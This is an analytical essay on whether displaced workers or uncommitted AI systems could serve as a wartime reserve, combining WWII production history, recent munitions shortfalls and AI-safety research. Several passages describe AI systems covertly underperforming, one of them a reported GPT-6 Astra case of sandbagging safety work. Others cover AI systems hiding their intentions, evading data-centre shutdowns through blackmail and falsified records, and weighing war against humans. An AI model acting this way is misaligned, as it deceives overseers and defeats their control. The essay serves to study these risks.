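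A reserve could shorten the delay if it already had what AI needs. China is building power stations on a vast scale, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) suggests this could help it catch up with the United States. The electricity is of limited use while China is short of chips, but it would let the country expand quickly if the shortage eased. Countries with many factories could start making robots and drones sooner than others, as long as someone supplied the AI.

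Small economies may matter more than their size suggests. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so even the United States depends on a supplier abroad. Taiwan or the Netherlands could do more to slow a leader by withholding chips or chipmaking machines than a far larger economy could by entering a war. But the leader's existing chips would keep working, so the effect would build slowly unless the leader was expanding fast. Taiwan also lies close to China, while an ocean protected American factories in both world wars. And a country about to lose a vital supply may fight for it. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the United States cut off its oil.

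## Could idle people or idle AI systems serve as a reserve?

If AI did most of the world's production, the largest uncommitted resource might be the people whose work AI had replaced, or AI systems not yet used in the conflict, rather than a country. People might need such a reserve to resist misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Or two blocs might fight each other with rival AI systems while most people stood by. In either case, the reserve would have to meet the same five conditions as the United States: size, safety from attack, convertible output, willingness and speed.

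### How big it would have to be

A reserve can put the weaker of two sides ahead only if it is bigger than the gap between them. Suppose that rival blocs hold 51 and 47 per cent of the world's productive capacity, and people working without AI hold the other 2. If all those people join the weaker bloc, it still trails with 49 per cent. In 1941, by contrast, the United States produced about 61 per cent of the output of the Allied great powers, which was more than five times the gap between the other Allied great powers and the Axis.

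Adding capacity to the weaker side is only one way to close a gap.

| Per cent of world capacity | Stronger bloc | Weaker bloc |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 51 | 47 |
| People add their 2 to the weaker bloc | 51 | 49 |
| Saboteurs destroy 5 of the stronger bloc's capacity | 46 | 47 |
| AI systems with 3 of the stronger bloc's capacity change sides | 48 | 50 |

When capacity changes sides, one bloc loses what the other gains, so moving slightly more than half the gap between them is enough to reverse the lead. People might therefore achieve more by stopping machines than by working beside them. A weaker bloc with 49 per cent of capacity might also hold out without winning, as Britain and the Soviet Union might have done without America.

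These shares are invented, but an estimate of the number of AI workers can help us guess how the human share would change. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many there might be at first. He assumes that training the first system able to do remote work as well as a person takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

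At that point people would still do most of the work. The number of AI workers would have to grow roughly 800-fold, to about 245 billion, for people's share to fall to 2 per cent, which would take nearly ten years if the number doubled every year. This rough count treats every worker as equal, though human hands would be worth more than that while robots were scarce. Still, it suggests that human labour would be a large reserve early on and a small one later.

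### Workers without factories

Idle workers in an AI economy would be unused capacity, as the American unemployed were in 1938, but they would be harder to put to work. In 1940, American workers joined firms with experience making steel and engines, often in new plants that the government had paid for. Factories in an AI economy would be designed for robots and run by software. To build their own, people displaced by AI would need machine tools, chips and electricity, which would mostly come from the AI economy. They would be more like the people of Britain's colonies in 1913, who were numerous but produced little beyond what they needed to survive.

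Idle people might also lack the needed skills. Once a job looks likely to disappear, firms stop training people for it and young people stop choosing it, possibly years before a machine can do it.

The United States also had an ocean between its factories and the enemy, but people would live in the middle of the AI economy and depend on it for food, power and medicine. A misaligned AI that controlled the electricity supply could starve a city, as the German navy tried to starve Britain. Farmers who fed themselves would be harder to starve, but they would have little to spare for a war, as the Russian government found with its peasants.

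People would surely be willing to fight for their survival. Their willingness is less clear in a contest between AI blocs, because many would work for one of the blocs or live on its payments. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička expects some of them to form an "AI-loyalist" camp that defends the AI industry against those it has put out of work (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Unlike the United States in the world wars, humanity also has no single government that could commit its whole economy.

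### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose much of their influence before any conflict started. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people's interests largely because they need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so most production consists of people making things for other people. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need has given governments a reason to educate people and extend the vote, and may protect citizens more than elections do.

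Oil states are a partial example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A government that lives on oil revenue does not have to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, every government could be in that position. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms would replace staff because their competitors had, and governments would automate their offices and armies to keep up with rival countries.

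Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The effect on armies is already visible in Ukraine, where a brigade overran Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 using armed ground vehicles and drones, with no Ukrainian soldier on the battlefield. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that desertion and mutiny stop being problems for a government once robots do the fighting. Robots would not mutiny and force commanders to change their plans, as French soldiers did in 1917. Severini thinks the power to refuse would pass to the firms that build and maintain the machines. Google, for example, left a Pentagon AI project in 2018 after its employees protested. But employees have this influence only while the firm needs them.

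*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, offers one reply: people who lost their wages would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half. The result would be a small group of very rich and powerful people. According to the notes, there is no clear reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would also lose control, unless the AI was misaligned. The notes put the chance of everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

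This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but human labour would still be a poor reserve, because both sides agree that it would be worth little. The few owners would have AI systems to commit to a war, while everyone else would have at most shares, whose value depends on courts and police enforcing ownership. Index funds may also be a poor way to keep a share of an economy in which most of the valuable firms are new.

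Jedlička objects instead that the argument treats society as passive, when people have often fought technologies that threatened their living. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. Early conflict does seem likely, but the looms and threshing machines stayed, and Jedlička notes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. To use their power to withhold work, people will have to act while others still need that work.

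### Shells since 2022

Arms production is taking longer to expand now than it did in the 1940s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155-millimetre artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described by Breaking Defense (2026). Shell output had thus grown to about two and a half times its starting rate in four years, whereas American munitions output as a whole rose twentyfold between 1940 and 1943.

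One factory forges the steel body of a shell, and another fills it with explosive. Forging has held up production (Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026)). The army spent $469 million on a forging plant at Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024, but by March 2026 the plant had not made one part that met the contract's specifications (CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026)). By comparison, DuPont's explosives plant at Memphis took six months to build in 1940.

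Other programmes have had similar trouble. The contractor for a new tank shell delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*). The government has only one plant for howitzer barrels, and the Pentagon worries that the plant cannot meet demand (Peck's *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026)). In April 2024 a US Navy review found that its main new submarines, frigates and aircraft carrier were running one to three years late.

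The comparison with the 1940s is a little unfair, because the United States has not mobilized as it did in 1942, when it stopped making civilian cars. It would do better if its survival were at stake, but Hacker expects full mobilization to take much longer than it did then. In 1940 the United States had more spare commercial industry to convert than any other country. Much of its manufacturing has since moved abroad, weapons have become more complicated, and their parts now come from all over the world.

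Four years would be far too long in a contest with an economy that doubled every year, because that economy would grow sixteenfold in that time. People could speed up their own factories by using AI to run them, but they would then be relying on the second kind of reserve.

### Idle computers

AI systems could switch tasks far faster than workers or factories could. A data centre could answer customers' questions in the morning and search for flaws in an enemy's software in the afternoon, and a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Karnofsky's estimate also describes a conversion, in which a company stops training its next model and uses the same machines to run hundreds of millions of copies of the current one.

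Most of the computing power a government mobilized would be diverted from customers or research. AI chips are expensive and soon go out of date, so their owners have good reason to keep them busy. The speed also applies only to work that software can do, such as planning a campaign, breaking into a network or designing a shell. Workers would still have to make the shell.

The models most widely available to a latecomer are open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in December 2026. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both gaps would be larger if they included the leading companies' unreleased models. A few months is very little by the standards of 1941, but if technology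 advanced ten times faster than it does now, a gap of three to seven months would be equivalent to two and a half to six years at today's pace.

No company can switch off an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. But the enemy can download it too, and whoever has more chips can run more copies, so the size of an AI reserve depends mainly on how many chips neither side controls. A copy of a model can survive on a disk, but the largest data centres are easy to find because they are enormous and need a great deal of power. An enemy could bomb them or hack into them.

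### Whose side would they be on?

Unlike the American factories that supplied the side the United States chose in both world wars, an AI reserve might have aims of its own. If so, some of its systems might help people, some might help other AI systems, and some might do neither.

Karnofsky thinks competing AI systems would not keep one another in check if they shared aims that differ from people's and were willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI against the total strength of people. He compares this to a civil war, in which rebels avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can win. In the meantime the AI systems would behave well, so people would go on building more of them and connecting them to factories and weapons. Any AI systems that people turned to for help against a revolt could be part of it.

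He accepts that people could make a revolt harder by shutting down the data centres, but he thinks the AI systems could get round this. They could recruit or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake a company's records so that its machines seemed to be doing their normal work. They could then hide in many places and build up weapons until governments were afraid to attack.

Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow people and work together, so his essay shows only what would follow if they did. The crucial question is how strongly the loyalties of different systems would be correlated. Suppose five AI systems each have a one-in-five chance of turning against people. All five would turn together only once in 3,125 cases if the chances are independent, but one time in five if a single shared flaw in their training decides the matter for all of them.

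There is some evidence that AI systems differ from one another, and some that they are alike. Jedlička argues that a developer's early choices of data, training methods and rules leave lasting traces, which later models may inherit. Models from different countries already behave differently on some subjects. But developers use similar methods, and Chinese companies have trained some of their models on the output of American ones. Copies of one model are the worst case, because even a million of them would probably all come over or all stay away.

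An AI system held in reserve could also withhold effort without saying so, and a general who was counting on it would find out too late. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model had quietly done worse work on some safety research tasks that it had ethical doubts about.

### Bargaining with AI

AI systems with different aims might still make an agreement with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies a standard theory of war to this case. War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

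Suppose the AI side and people are dividing a prize worth 1. The AI side would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce its payoff by *a* and people's by *b*. The AI side should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and people should agree to give it any share below *p* + *b*. If *p* is 0.5 and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, any deal that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

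He thinks this is likely to break down for three reasons.

1. The sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each insists on at least 0.6, and there is not enough to go round. AI abilities are hard to measure, and nobody has ever fought such a war.

2. The balance of power may be shifting. If the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 80 per cent next year, it will then want at least 0.7, whatever it promises now. People could expect 0.4 by fighting at once and at most 0.3 by waiting. Japan's navy reasoned in much the same way in 1941.

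3. Wars stay limited when the two sides can recognize the same limits, such as borders or the safety of civilians. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare.

The first two reasons would also make a reserve dangerous to build. If nobody knew which side the idle AI systems would join, both sides could expect to win. If people were visibly building a reserve that would be ready in a year, the AI side would have a reason to attack before then.

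Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, building AI systems that analyse information as people do, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. He and the lawyer Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) for letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, which would give them something to lose from a war. He admits that his analysis applies only to AI systems about as powerful as people, because much stronger ones could win with almost no losses.

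Bargaining is probably the best reason for hope, because it does not require AI systems to share people's values. Roosevelt and Stalin wanted very different things after the war and still fought on the same side. An AI system that expected to do badly under a rival AI might likewise prefer people as allies.

Slightly misaligned AI systems might also help. If they do not deliberately sabotage their work, people could use them to research how to align the next generation, and each generation might do this better than the last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes this possibility and the opposite one, in which the first systems are misaligned enough to pretend to help.

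People can also check work without trusting whoever did it. In *AI Control*, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had a strong model that they did not trust write computer programs. A weaker model that they did trust looked for hidden flaws, and people examined a small number of suspicious cases. This caught planted flaws much more often than simpler methods did. Even a small amount of human labour therefore has an important use, as long as the weaker model does not fall too far behind the stronger one.

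### Plans for a reserve

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of GDP and of major business decisions, limit AI's influence and strengthen human control. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They aim to keep people from becoming idle, rather than to prepare idle people for an emergency.

Military planners have thought more about preparation. Hacker wants the Pentagon to copy the best of the army's planning between the wars, including the small practice orders that let firms learn to make weapons. He also wants weapons simple enough for many firms to make. He is writing about a war with China, and even for that, preparation has hardly begun. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to its needs (Peck's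 *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (2026)).

A reserve of human labour for an AI economy would need similar preparation. It might include factories and power stations that people can run without AI, stores of food and spare parts, and regular practice for the workers. An AI reserve might consist of chips and tested models that a government kept disconnected from every network. None of these works estimates how large either reserve would need to be, and nobody seems to have worked out who would command them or how to test the loyalty of a system that has never had a chance to betray anyone. Disconnected models would also be out of date within months, so the government would have to replace them regularly, probably with new models from the same companies whose systems the reserve was meant to guard against.
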